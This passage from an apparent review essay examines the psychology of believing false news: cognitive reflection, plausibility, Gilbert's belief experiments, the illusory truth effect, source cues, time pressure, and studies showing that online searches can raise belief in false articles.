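| Republicans, Lucid | −0.11 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.06 | −0.07 |

None of the correlations for slanted headlines is positive, so reflection doesn't seem to have made anyone more likely to accept them. But in three of the four groups, the correlation was weaker for slanted headlines that suited a person's own side than for false ones. Among Democrats on Mechanical Turk, it was −0.36 for false headlines and −0.04 for slanted ones. Correlations were also weaker on Lucid, where CRT scores were lower and varied less.

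Slanted headlines aren't quite plausible falsehoods, however. Ross and colleagues chose headlines that were equally partisan, not equally plausible. They also asked participants whether a headline was both unbiased and accurate, and the word "stupid" is enough for a reader to say no. A reader can reject the headline about Trump without knowing anything about the interview, whereas the wording of the headline about nurses doesn't show whether it is true.

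The result hardest to reconcile with the classical reasoning account is that reflective Republicans on Mechanical Turk were less likely than other Republicans to believe true headlines that suited Democrats (−0.21). We would expect this if those headlines sounded unlikely to Republicans and the reflective ones paid more attention to that. Motivated reasoning also predicts it. Ross and colleagues mention both motivated reasoning and differences in prior beliefs, and note that the earlier surveys showed no such difference between the parties.

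### Plausible and implausible conspiracy theories

Studies of conspiracy theories compare plausible and implausible claims more directly. Hattersley, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Of tinfoil hats and thinking caps*, found that reasoning was more strongly related to belief in implausible conspiracy theories than in plausible ones. *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* found that people with higher CRT scores believed implausible theories less, but that CRT scores were not significantly related to belief in theories that other people had rated above the midpoint of a 10-point plausibility scale.

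Real conspiracy theories differ in many ways besides plausibility, such as how famous they are. Frenken, Reusch and Imhoff (2024) avoided some of these differences in *Just Because It's a Conspiracy Theory* by inventing their own theories. They had people rate a range of fictitious theories, then kept three that seemed plausible and three that didn't (Imhoff and Bertlich, 2024, *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*). In one plausible theory, a shadowy organisation called New Horizon uses artificial intelligence to sway elections. In one implausible theory, the government of a country called Lumaria stages a terrorist attack on a train station to stay in power.

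A new group of participants then said how far they agreed with each theory. Those who did worse on the CRT agreed more with the implausible theories, as did those who relied more on intuition and those who found depth in meaningless sentences full of buzzwords. None of these measures was related to agreement with the plausible theories.

The plausible and implausible theories might have differed in other ways, so in a second study the researchers changed the plausibility of a single theory. Participants read about an event and several possible explanations, one of them a conspiracy. Over three rounds, some participants received evidence for the conspiracy and others received evidence for a different explanation. When the evidence supported a different explanation, people who preferred rational thinking believed the conspiracy less, and people who were impressed by the buzzword sentences believed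 it more. When the evidence supported the conspiracy, neither measure was related to belief.

These results suggest that reflection does little to protect people from claims that sound true. Reflective people were no more likely than others to believe the plausible theories, so the results don't show that reflection makes people more vulnerable. An invented theory is neither true nor false in the way a headline is, so participants couldn't check it against facts they remembered. In the second study, believing the conspiracy was reasonable when the evidence supported it, so we can't count that belief as an error.

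Imhoff and Bertlich argue that researchers who test only implausible theories may be measuring a general readiness to agree with unlikely claims. In their own work, people who believed more conspiracy theories were less supportive of democratic principles, but this link did not hold once they accounted for how readily people believed implausible statements unrelated to conspiracies. In surveys of far-fetched fake news, the CRT may likewise partly predict who will agree with almost anything.

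Researchers don't always agree on which claims are plausible. Imhoff and Bertlich consider the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale, a widely used questionnaire, rather implausible because it includes claims about aliens and mind control. *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* found no difference in CRT performance between groups of people who endorsed the scale's theories to different degrees. One explanation it offers is that the theories may be plausible.

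Even among people who believe implausible claims, a low CRT score may not be a sign of laziness. *Thinking false and slow* (Martire, Robson and colleagues, 2023) compared 162 people who strongly believed that global warming is a hoax, that vaccines are harmful and this is covered up, or that the earth is flat with 502 people who believed none of these. The believers typically solved three of seven CRT puzzles, and the others solved five. But the believers took longer (a median of 183 seconds against 144), and tempting wrong answers made up about the same share of both groups' mistakes. If the believers had been avoiding effort, they should have been quicker, and tempting answers should have made up a larger share of their mistakes.

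### Which falsehoods people want removed

If reflection offers less protection against plausible falsehoods, it matters how much harm they do. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) reports two findings from *Misaligned Moderation?*, a 2026 working paper by Jalbert and Wack. Removing false content reduced people's wider belief in conspiracies only when the content was plausible. But when ordinary people chose what to remove, they tended to pick the implausible content.

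This choice makes sense to the person choosing, because an implausible claim arouses suspicion, while someone who believes a plausible falsehood has no reason to want it taken down. But removing implausible content may achieve little, since most people would have rejected it anyway. The finding concerns the effect of no longer seeing a claim, so it doesn't show how people would have judged the claim if they had thought harder.

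Wack and colleagues found that volunteer fact-checkers on the social network X are less likely to correct claims that are plausible and hard to check. They credit Pennycook and Rand with showing that people accept plausible falsehoods because checking them feels unnecessary, but that goes beyond the evidence. Pennycook and Rand showed that people with low CRT scores were more likely to believe falsehoods, most of which were implausible. In most of the few studies that separate plausible from implausible claims, the link with reflection is weaker or missing for the plausible ones.

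## Experiments on the cues people use when they spend little effort

If people believe whatever they read unless they make the effort to doubt it, avoiding effort leads directly to false beliefs. If they instead rely on easy cues, such as whether a headline sounds familiar or who published it, their mistakes depend on how reliable those cues are.

### Is belief the effortless response?

Daniel Gilbert's claim that understanding a statement begins with believing it goes back to the philosopher Spinoza. Descartes had held that people first understand a statement and then accept or reject it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the two views to two libraries. In Descartes's library, the librarian puts a blue tag on nonfiction and a red tag on fiction, so an untagged book is one that nobody has read yet. In Spinoza's, the librarian tags only the fiction.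 This saves a lot of work if most of the books are nonfiction, but a new novel looks like nonfiction until the librarian tags it.

Both librarians give the same answers about every book once they have finished, so someone has to interrupt them to tell the two systems apart. Gilbert and colleagues did this with 35 students who thought they were learning Hopi words. Each student read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the first noun was made up. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Afterwards the students said which statements had been true.

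| What students remembered | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statements as true | 55% | 58% |
| False statements as false | 55% | 35% |
| True statements as false | 22% | 17% |
| False statements as true | 21% | 33% |

Interruption harmed memory only for the false statements, as we would expect if rejecting a statement takes an extra step. The students don't seem to have simply guessed "true" when unsure, because when they mistook a new statement for one they had seen, they called it false more often than true. But each student had only two interrupted statements of each kind, so each percentage in the right-hand column comes from about 70 answers.

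In a second experiment, 20 women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy. Interruption cut their correct answers about the insincere men from 65 to 35 percent and left those about the sincere men roughly unchanged. The result was the same whether the women learned that a smile was false before or after they saw it. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people may be unable to disbelieve something from the start, even when they know in advance that it is false.

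Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone then looked at the consequences in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). People acted as judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. According to the essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, undistracted readers gave the two criminals similar sentences, averaging 7.03 and 6.03 years. When readers had to search for digits while reading, one sentence was nearly twice as long as the other.

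### Replies to Gilbert

Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) found in *The Power of the Truth Bias* that false statements can influence people who know they are false and aren't distracted. In their first experiment, 74 Belgian students listened to crime reports in which one voice gave the true statements and another the false ones. Half of the students also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir*. False statements that made a crime seem worse led to harsher judgments, and the effect was about as large among students who only listened (d = 0.57) as among those who also counted (d = 0.48). A lack of effort therefore can't be the whole explanation. The bias was weaker when Pantazi and colleagues presented statements as a list instead of a story, and a feed of headlines is more like a list.

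Gilbert's Hopi statements were also unusual. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, point out that knowing a monishna is *not* a star is useless, whereas knowing a washing powder is not eco-friendly is useful. People may forget the first because it isn't worth remembering. They showed 208 people claims about invented products, most with a badge marking them true or false, and used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. People remembered "true" and "false" badges about equally well, which fits Descartes's account better than Spinoza's.

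Their default guess, however, depended on what they had learned to expect. People who had forgotten a badge guessed "true" about two thirds of the time or more when most badges had said "true", but only about a quarter of the time when most had said "false".

The bias towards "true" also seems to depend on how plausible the statement is. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements that varied in plausibility. They found no such bias for implausible statements, which people seemed to take as false from the start. *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019), an earlier presentation of this research, reports that people mistook false statements for true ones more often than the opposite when the statements were plausible, and that this pattern reversed when they were implausible.

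Psychologists haven't settled the matter. *Processing of veracity cues*, a 2025 study, again found that people mistook false information for true more often than the reverse. But if Vorms and colleagues are right, plausibility affects judgment from the start. The headline "Senate votes to end overtime pay for nurses" would seem true unless the reader made an effort to question it, while an absurd headline would seem false without any effort. This would help the cognitive miser account explain belief in plausible falsehoods, but not why the surveys found the clearest link between reflection and belief for implausible headlines, which even a lazy reader should reject.

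### Doubting the news

People in experiments don't believe most headlines. Sultan and colleagues pooled American experiments and found no overall lean towards "true" or "false". The estimate was −0.03, where a positive number would mean a lean towards "true", and its likely range included zero. Participants leaned towards "true" in some experiments and towards "false" in others.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 publications with 194,438 participants from 40 countries and found a lean towards doubt. People's ratings of true news fell further short of full belief than their ratings of false news rose above complete disbelief. For example, Hubeny and colleagues' participants believed 46 percent of the true political headlines and 28 percent of the false ones. They were 54 points short of full belief on the true headlines and 28 points above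 complete disbelief on the false ones, a difference of 26 points towards doubt. Across all the studies, the difference was 0.32 standard deviations, which is small next to people's ability to tell true news from false, at 1.12 standard deviations.

People doubted headlines with a picture more than headlines without one. They also doubted news that suited the other side much more than news that suited their own, which they showed no reliable tendency to believe or doubt.

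These results don't refute Gilbert. A participant who rates a headline on a four-point scale has had time to believe it and then change her mind, and the researchers see only her final rating. The accuracy question may also make people warier, as Kahan suggested about the surveys.

The choice of headlines matters even more. Most of the studies took their false news from fact-checking sites such as Snopes. Three papers instead collected new headlines from news outlets and had fact-checkers or the researchers rate them soon after publication. Their combined 10,170 American participants were worse at telling true from false than participants in the other studies, and they leaned towards belief. Fact-checkers may tend to pick stories that look suspicious, so people's doubt in the other studies may partly reflect which falsehoods they saw. People seem more likely to lean towards belief than doubt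 when nobody has yet flagged a falsehood.

### Familiarity

The best-studied cue is familiarity. In 1977 Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate how true various trivia statements were over several sessions, repeating some statements and showing others only once. According to *The truth revisited*, ratings of the repeated statements rose whether or not they were true, and ratings of the new ones didn't change. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign that it is true.

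In most later experiments, people first read some statements, often while sorting them by topic or rating how interesting they are. After a delay of minutes or weeks, they judge the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026) puts the average effect at about half a standard deviation. The effect occurs in young children, old people and even professional fact-checkers, and warnings reduce it without removing it.

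Knowledge doesn't reliably protect people either. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted what people already knew. This matters for the cognitive miser account because these people had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it, like the reader who has heard of the August recess but doesn't think of it. Some evidence suggests knowledge can help, though. Zajdler and Schnuerch cite a study in which older adults were less swayed than younger ones by falsehoods they knew to be false, but equally swayed by falsehoods they didn't recognize.

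Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found in 2018 that repetition also made fake news headlines seem more accurate. Lemaire and colleagues showed their adolescents and young adults half of the headlines once, then asked them how accurate all of the headlines were. Every age group rated the repeated headlines as more accurate. The effect was slightly larger for false headlines (d = 0.70) than for true ones (d = 0.56), and 11-year-olds were no more susceptible than adults.

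A little mental effort may prevent repetition from making a claim seem truer. According to Zajdler and Schnuerch, the average effect of repetition disappears if people judge whether each statement is true when they first see it. They may later remember their verdict instead of just the claim, or they may simply want to be consistent. People scrolling through a feed seldom judge what they see, so most of it can become familiar without being checked.

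### Repetition and absurd claims

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand also found that repetition didn't make people believe known falsehoods as absurd as "The earth is a perfect square". Researchers disagree about how absurd a claim must be for repetition to fail. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports conflicting evidence on whether repetition works equally well for plausible and implausible statements. The effect is usually larger for ambiguous statements.

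Part of the disagreement may come from how we measure belief. Suppose people vary in how true a claim feels to them, following a bell curve, and repetition makes every claim feel truer by half a standard deviation. That same shift would add many more believers for some claims than for others.

| Believe the claim when new | Believe it when repeated |
|---|---|
| 50% | 69% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 1% | 3% |
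| 0.01% | 0.06% |

Repetition raises belief in the claim people were unsure of by 19 percentage points, and belief in the absurd one by almost nothing. An experimenter with a hundred participants would conclude that repetition had no effect on the absurd claim. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, a 2026 replication study, makes a similar point about conspiracy theories. An earlier experiment had found a smaller effect for them than for trivia, but people had also found them less plausible to begin with, which could explain the whole difference.

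If the table is roughly right, repetition increases belief most when a falsehood is plausible. A reader half inclined to believe the headline about nurses needs only a little more persuasion to accept it.

### How much familiarity changes belief

Sultan and colleagues estimated the effect of familiarity from six experiments in which 2,619 people said whether they had seen each headline before. People were much more likely to judge a headline true if it was familiar (β = 1.03), whereas the effect of a headline suiting their own party was 0.29. Familiarity lowered people's threshold for accepting a headline but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

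We can illustrate the size of the change with a reader who has the average d′ of 1.19 and no overall lean towards belief or disbelief. If familiarity lowers her acceptance threshold (c) by 1.03, we can set c at −0.515 for familiar headlines and +0.515 for unfamiliar ones. The formulas for d′ and c then give approximate rates of belief.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed |
|---|---|---|
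| Familiar | 87% | 47% |
| Unfamiliar | 53% | 13% |

She tells true from false equally well in both rows, but her accuracy depends on which stories she has seen before. If she has seen the true stories, she believes 87 percent of them and only 13 percent of the false ones. If she has repeatedly seen the false stories, she believes 47 percent of them and 53 percent of the unfamiliar true ones, which is hardly better than guessing.

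Sultan and colleagues relied on people's own reports of familiarity. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that repeats headlines, because believing a story may make people more likely to think they have seen it. Sultan and colleagues also suggest that familiarity may explain part of what looks like partisan bias, since people come across more news that suits their own side and may believe it because they recognise it.

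### Do reflective people escape?

If people rely on familiarity because they don't think, those who think more should rely on it less. Lemaire and colleagues found no relationship between the size of a person's illusory truth effect and their score on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT).

Other results conflict. Zajdler and Schnuerch describe a series of large studies by De Keersmaecker and colleagues in which neither cognitive ability nor a preference for deliberation made any difference. Stump and colleagues found that a preference for deliberation did matter, more so after ten minutes than after a week. In one experiment by Newman and colleagues, people who enjoy thinking were *more* swayed by repetition, but the next experiment did not replicate this.

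Zajdler and Schnuerch blame poor measurement for much of the confusion. A person's illusory truth effect is her average rating of repeated statements minus her average rating of new ones, and both averages are noisy. How reliably an experiment ranks people depends on the number of statements of each kind, L, and on γ, which is the real variation between people divided by the random variation in a single person's answers:

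reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

In the datasets they analysed, the median γ was 0.41. With 10 statements of each kind, that gives a reliability of 0.46, and with 50 it gives 0.81. The median reliability in practice was 0.62. Suppose the true correlation between reflection and the illusory truth effect were 0.30. Measured with that reliability and a four-item CRT with a reliability of 0.53, it would shrink to

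0.30 × √(0.62 × 0.53) ≈ 0.17

Lemaire and colleagues had enough participants to detect a correlation of 0.17. If their measure of the effect was less reliable than the median, though, the correlation would appear smaller, and they might have missed it. The evidence therefore counts against a strong protective effect of reflection, but a weak one is still possible. Reflective people are also better at judging headlines overall, probably for some reason other than resistance to familiarity.

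### Source

Another quick cue is the name of the publisher, which, unlike familiarity, helped people tell true headlines from false ones. Sultan and colleagues found that people had higher truth sensitivity in studies that displayed the source of each headline (β = 0.44). For a reader with no tendency to favor "true" or "false" answers, an increase of that size around the average would raise the share of headlines judged correctly from about 69 to 76 percent. Republicans benefited more than Democrats.

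Pfänder and Altay found no such benefit. People were slightly worse at telling true from false in the studies that showed a source, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both analyses combine studies that differ in many other ways, including the headlines. Pfänder and Altay's covers 40 countries, while Sultan and colleagues' covers only the United States. Earlier experiments that changed only the source found mixed or small effects, so the figure of 0.44 probably overstates the effect of the source's name alone.

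A source can help only if readers know which sources to trust, and many apparently do. Pfänder and Altay cite research in the United States and Europe in which the public's trust in news outlets agreed closely with fact-checkers' ratings. They suggest that people may protect themselves more by avoiding unreliable outlets than by spotting false stories. Avoiding an outlet takes very little effort, and an experiment with preselected headlines can't detect it.

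### Emotion, and what people say they go by

A headline can also seem true because of how it makes the reader feel. Martel, Pennycook and Rand argued in 2020 that people who rely on emotion are more likely to believe fake news. That fits the cognitive miser account, since reacting emotionally to a claim is faster than checking it.

It is less clear which feelings matter. Pfänder and Altay describe false news as more surprising, more disgusting, funnier and less negative than true news, but Battista, Lanciano and Curci (2025), in *A Survey on the Criteria Used to Judge (Fake) News*, cite research in which it was more negative. Strong feelings don't always lead to belief, because some readers treat an emotional headline as a warning.

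Battista and colleagues asked 329 Italian volunteers how they decide that a news story is true, and then how they decide that one is fake. The volunteers could choose as many criteria as they liked from a list.

| Criterion | To judge news true | To judge news fake |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent content | 65% | 41% |
| Confirmation in other sources | 64% | 36% |
| Reliable source | 61% | 40% |
| References to scientific studies | 57% | 26% |
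| Other people sharing it | 15% | 22% |
| Emotions it arouses | 7% | 14% |

(The paper also reports that 88 percent look for unusual or superfluous details in fake news. That would be 291 people, but its own comparison counts only 214 choices of this criterion for true and fake news together, so the figure is probably a mistake.)

These volunteers say they read carefully, check stories elsewhere and pay little attention to their feelings. The few who do go by emotion or by what others share do so more to reject news than to accept it. Battista and colleagues suggest that people judge news to be fake more intuitively than they judge it to be true, since the volunteers name fewer criteria for judging it fake.

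The researchers recruited the volunteers, mostly young women, through social media, word of mouth and a psychology course. People tend to describe their habits as better than they are, and may also be unaware of those habits, like the people in the card experiment who drifted towards the easier deck without noticing any difference. The survey's list also left out having heard a story before, the cue with the strongest experimental support, so the survey couldn't have detected it even if the volunteers had known that they used it.

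### When shortcuts pay

Gilbert and colleagues observed that a library with mostly nonfiction can sensibly tag only the fiction. Similarly, most of what people hear from friends, colleagues and newspapers is true, so believing it by default saves effort and seldom leads to error. Familiarity can be a good cue for the same reason. A fact has one true version and many possible false ones, so a claim that someone keeps hearing is more likely to be the true version than any particular false one.

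Signal detection theory can say exactly how credulous a reader should be. If a proportion p of the headlines she sees are true, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she will be right most often with the threshold

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With d′ at 1.19 and half the headlines true, the best c is 0. With 90 percent true, it is −1.85, and she should then believe 99 percent of true headlines and 89 percent of false ones. The table shows how often she would be right with each threshold.

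| | 90% of headlines true | 50% of headlines true |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral threshold (c = 0) | 72% right | 72% right |
| Credulous threshold (c = −1.85) | 90% right | 55% right |

The credulous reader believes nearly all the false headlines she sees, but she does best where falsehoods are rare. In a typical experiment, where half of the headlines are false, her judgment would seem poor. The calculation also assumes that believing a falsehood is no worse than doubting a truth, which may well not hold for a nurse about to join a protest.

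Real participants are stricter than this reader, so they reject more true headlines. If Hubeny and colleagues' participants judged 90 true and 10 false headlines at the same rates as in the experiment, they would believe about 3 falsehoods and reject about 49 truths. Pfänder and Altay similarly argue that doubting reliable news may do more damage than believing fake news, because people see far more reliable news.

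Shortcuts fail when the share of true claims changes without the reader noticing, or when somebody imitates the cue. Nadarevic and Bell's participants adjusted their guesses to the share of false claims, but the researchers had told them whether most of the claims were true. Nobody tells social media users how much of their feed is false on a given day. The algorithms choose posts based on what a user has responded to before, so a false story that once caught the user's attention may come back in several versions until it feels familiar.

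Publishers of false news can copy a trusted source even more directly. Battista and colleagues list ABCnews.com.co among the websites set up to publish fake stories. A reader who trusts the site because she recognises the American broadcaster's name is using a cue that would be reliable almost anywhere else.

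## Experiments that make people think longer or look things up

The surveys compared people who reflect a lot with people who reflect little, so they couldn't show that anyone would judge news better by thinking harder. Experimenters can test this directly. Some have limited people's thinking with a deadline or a distracting task, and compared their answers with those of people who had neither. Others have had people discuss a story, or look it up, before judging it.

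### A rushed answer and a second look

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, used the two-response method that Bago and De Neys had applied to the bat-and-ball problem. They had 1,012 Mechanical Turk workers each judge 16 political headlines taken from Pennycook and Rand's surveys. Half of the headlines were false, and among both the true and the false ones, half favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. About 600 participants saw every headline twice. The first time, they had to remember a pattern of five dots and say within seven seconds whether the headline accurately described a real event. The headline then reappeared without the dots or the deadline, and they could change their answer. The other 400 or so judged each headline once, with no time limit.

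On the second look, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. Bago and colleagues estimated the odds that a participant would call a headline accurate, meaning the chance that she does divided by the chance that she doesn't. Between the first answer and the second, the odds fell by about a third for a false headline (a change of −0.38 on a logarithmic scale) and hardly changed for a true one (−0.02).

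If 30 percent of rushed readers believe a false headline, the odds of belief are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Reducing those odds by a third gives 0.29, so 23 percent would still believe the headline after a second look, about a quarter fewer than before. On the same estimates, about 67 percent would believe a true headline both times. A second look would therefore make readers better at telling true from false, with truth sensitivity (d′) rising from 0.97 to 1.18, and slightly stricter, with the acceptance threshold (c) rising from 0.04 to 0.16.

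The gain from extra time was the same whichever party a headline favoured. People believed headlines that suited their own side more readily, but this gap was equally wide in rushed and considered answers. The gap should have widened if people had used the extra time to defend their party. It might have narrowed if the bias came from checking only unwelcome headlines, since everyone now had time to check them all.

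In a preliminary experiment with 623 people and non-political headlines, those who first answered in a hurry still did slightly worse on their second try than those who took their time from the start. With political headlines, this happened only for stories that favored the side the reader opposed. Thinking later may therefore not fully undo a snap judgment made while scrolling.

People with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) were better at telling true headlines from false ones even when rushed, and their advantage grew when they had time. The surveys may therefore have measured both good intuition and deliberation.

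Bago and colleagues chose a seven-second deadline because that was the average time people took to read a headline in a trial run. Slower readers may therefore have run out of time to read as well as to think. Most of the false headlines in Pennycook and Rand's surveys were also implausible, the kind people are most likely to recognize as false on a second look.

### Less time or less memory

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, used a deadline without the dots. The 760 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, judged 32 headlines and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Half had to answer within six seconds. The researchers left out headlines that nearly everyone got right or nearly everyone got wrong in earlier tests, and those that many people already knew. Some of the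 same researchers later pooled the 31 American experiments.

Participants with a deadline judged 69.6 percent of the headlines correctly, against 72.7 percent for the others. The deadline lowered truth sensitivity but made no detectable difference to the threshold. For a typical headline that the reader hadn't seen before, the estimates imply roughly these rates of belief:

| | d′ | c | True headlines believed | False headlines believed |
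|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 1.44 | 0.39 | 63% | 13% |
| Six seconds | 1.17 | 0.34 | 60% | 18% |

We would expect this if haste causes errors like Ann's (she couldn't tell true from false) and has little to do with errors like Ben's (he was too ready to believe). But the effect is small. Hurried participants made about 30 mistakes per 100 headlines, and those with money at stake and as much time as they liked still made 27.

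The difference may be small partly because the two groups differed little in effort. In a pilot study without a deadline, the typical answer took only 6.9 seconds, so the limit shortened most people's answers by a second or two. Experiments like this compare quick judgments with slightly quicker ones, so they can't show what several minutes of thought would do.

*Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* burdened people's memory instead of limiting their time. Chilean participants judged 32 COVID-19 headlines. For half of the headlines, they had to hold a five-digit number in mind while they judged. For the other half, they repeated the number before the headline appeared. Participants were slower and recalled the number less well when they had to hold it in mind, so the task did burden them, but they did not believe more of the false headlines.

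The participants had no deadline, so they could make up for the burden by taking longer, which they did. They also took part in late 2023, when most people had long since made up their minds about claims such as "COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility," and repeating an existing opinion takes little memory.

Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, tested the effect of limited reading time in daily life. For two weeks, 110 people received three phone notifications a day, each with an item based on a headline that a major outlet had just published. The language model GPT-4 paraphrased some of the headlines and inserted false information into others. Sometimes participants had only seven seconds to read the item, though they could then take as long as they liked to judge it.

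On a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely), people rated true news at 3.61 on average and false news at 2.63. The reading limit raised the rating of false news by 0.22 and had no detectable effect on true news. Without the limit, people rated true news 1.09 points higher than false news, and the limit shrank this gap by about a quarter.

These falsehoods were much closer to being plausible than the stories from Snopes were. They were real headlines with something changed, and readers on average rated them only slightly below "neither likely nor unlikely". Haste therefore seems to increase belief in plausible falsehoods too. However, hurried readers may have skimmed past the altered detail, so the harm may come from reading too little rather than thinking too little. Both save effort, but a reminder to reflect after reading would help only readers who had read the detail.

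### Thinking alone and thinking together

In *Thinking together*, Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026) tried to make people think more, whereas deadlines make them think less. They gave 111 college students two true and two false stories, each of which between 30 and 70 percent of people had judged correctly in a trial. One false story claimed that mammograms increase the risk of thyroid cancer. One true story was about a Canadian company that sells a version of Nutella containing marijuana.

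After first judging the stories, each student reconsidered two of them alone by writing down reasons to think them true or false, and discussed the other two for about six minutes in a video call with two other students. The researchers scored accuracy from 1 to 6. For false stories, the average score rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion, but only from 3.88 to 4.08 after writing alone, an increase that could be due to chance.

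This is the only one of these experiments in which people spent minutes on a single story, and doing so made little difference when they worked alone. Carbone and colleagues cite a similar result for reasoning problems, in which only 5 percent of people changed their minds after justifying their answers. People who write down their reasons tend to write the ones they already had. In a group, someone else may raise an objection they hadn't thought of or know something about mammograms that they don't. Discussion adds knowledge as well as effort, so its benefit doesn't show that the students had been lazy before.

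Some of the improvement may come from general suspicion. If we reverse the scores for the false stories, so that a high score means belief, we can compare them with the scores for the true ones.

| Average belief, from 1 to 6 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True stories | 3.30 | 3.15 |
| False stories | 3.14 | 2.78 |

At first, the students could hardly tell true stories from false ones. Afterwards they believed the false stories less, but they may also have believed the true ones a little less, although that drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison between group and solitary work uses only one false story of each kind per student, and its result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

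Students who began with the group discussions did better when they later wrote alone about a false story (3.72 to 4.17), while those who began alone did not improve on that task. Perhaps the discussion taught them what kinds of objection to look for, knowledge that Stanovich would call mindware.

### Sending people to a search engine

Advice on spotting false news often recommends searching online, because a search can supply facts that the reader lacks. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested that advice in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, and found that searching made people more likely to believe false articles.

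To study news before fact-checkers had published anything about it, the researchers picked popular articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets, usually within 48 or 72 hours of publication. They sent each article to participants and six professional fact-checkers at the same time, and counted it as false or misleading if that was the fact-checkers' most common verdict. Participants rated each article as true, false or misleading, or said they couldn't tell.

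In the first experiment, researchers encouraged a random half of 3,006 Americans to search online before judging whether articles were true. Searching raised the chance of rating a false article true by 5.7 percentage points, a 19 percent increase. This implies that belief in the false articles was about 30 percent without searching and about 36 percent after the encouragement.

In the next three experiments, each person judged an article before and after searching. The second experiment repeated the test on new articles. The third reused those articles three to six months later, when better information might have appeared. The fourth used articles about COVID-19 in June 2020, when news outlets were covering the subject heavily. In the fifth, the researchers required one group to search with Google, and a browser extension recorded what the searchers typed and what Google returned.

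The table gives the change in the percentage of people who rated articles true. The last column is the change for true articles minus the change for false ones, so a positive number means searching improved discernment.

| Experiment | False articles | True articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. Before and after, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
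| 4. Before and after, COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, search required | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

All five increases for false articles were statistically significant. The increases for true articles in the second and fourth experiments were not.

After searching, people believed more of the true articles as well as more of the false ones, and the differences between the two increases are small and go both ways. Searching seems mainly to have made people more inclined to believe whatever they looked up, with little change in their ability to tell true from false. Belief rose most for true articles from low-quality outlets (10.5 points in the first experiment, against 4.5 for mainstream ones). Readers have little reason to trust an unknown website until they find the same story elsewhere.

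Experiments 2 to 4 had no group that judged an article twice without searching, so a second look might account for some of the change. But in Bago and colleagues' study, a second look made participants believe false headlines less. Experiments 1 and 5, which compared separate, randomly assigned groups, also found effects in the same direction as the other three.

### Data voids

Aslett and colleagues explain the result with *data voids*, which are topics or search terms for which search engines find little reliable material. Low-quality sites copy stories from one another and use phrases that mainstream outlets don't. Fact-checkers never examine most false stories, and they may take days or weeks to check the others. A person who searches for one of these phrases soon after a story is published may find several sites that agree with each other and none that disagrees.

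The headline of one false article in the fifth experiment claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. A reliable outlet would be unlikely to use the word "engineered", which implies that somebody is causing the famine on purpose. None of the participants' searches for "famine" without that word returned an unreliable site, but 63 percent of their searches for "engineered famine" did.

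Across all the false articles, 77 percent of searches that used the article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site in the first ten results, compared with 21 percent of other searches. The gap remained when the researchers excluded the original article from the results (57 percent against 18). They identified unreliable sites using scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites for trustworthiness.

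Searching by pasting in a headline takes almost no effort, because the reader doesn't have to decide what the claim is, what would count against it or what question to ask. People with less digital literacy, meaning knowledge of how the internet works, did it more often. But only about 9 percent of searches used the headline or web address. By the figures above, these searches account for roughly a quarter of those that returned an unreliable site, and most of the rest must have returned one for some other reason.

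People who got at least a tenth of their search results from unreliable sites were more likely to believe the false article than people who hadn't searched. Those who saw only highly reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe it than people who hadn't searched. Aslett and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't prove that bad results caused the belief, because the researchers didn't assign the results at random. People who type different search terms may also already hold different beliefs.

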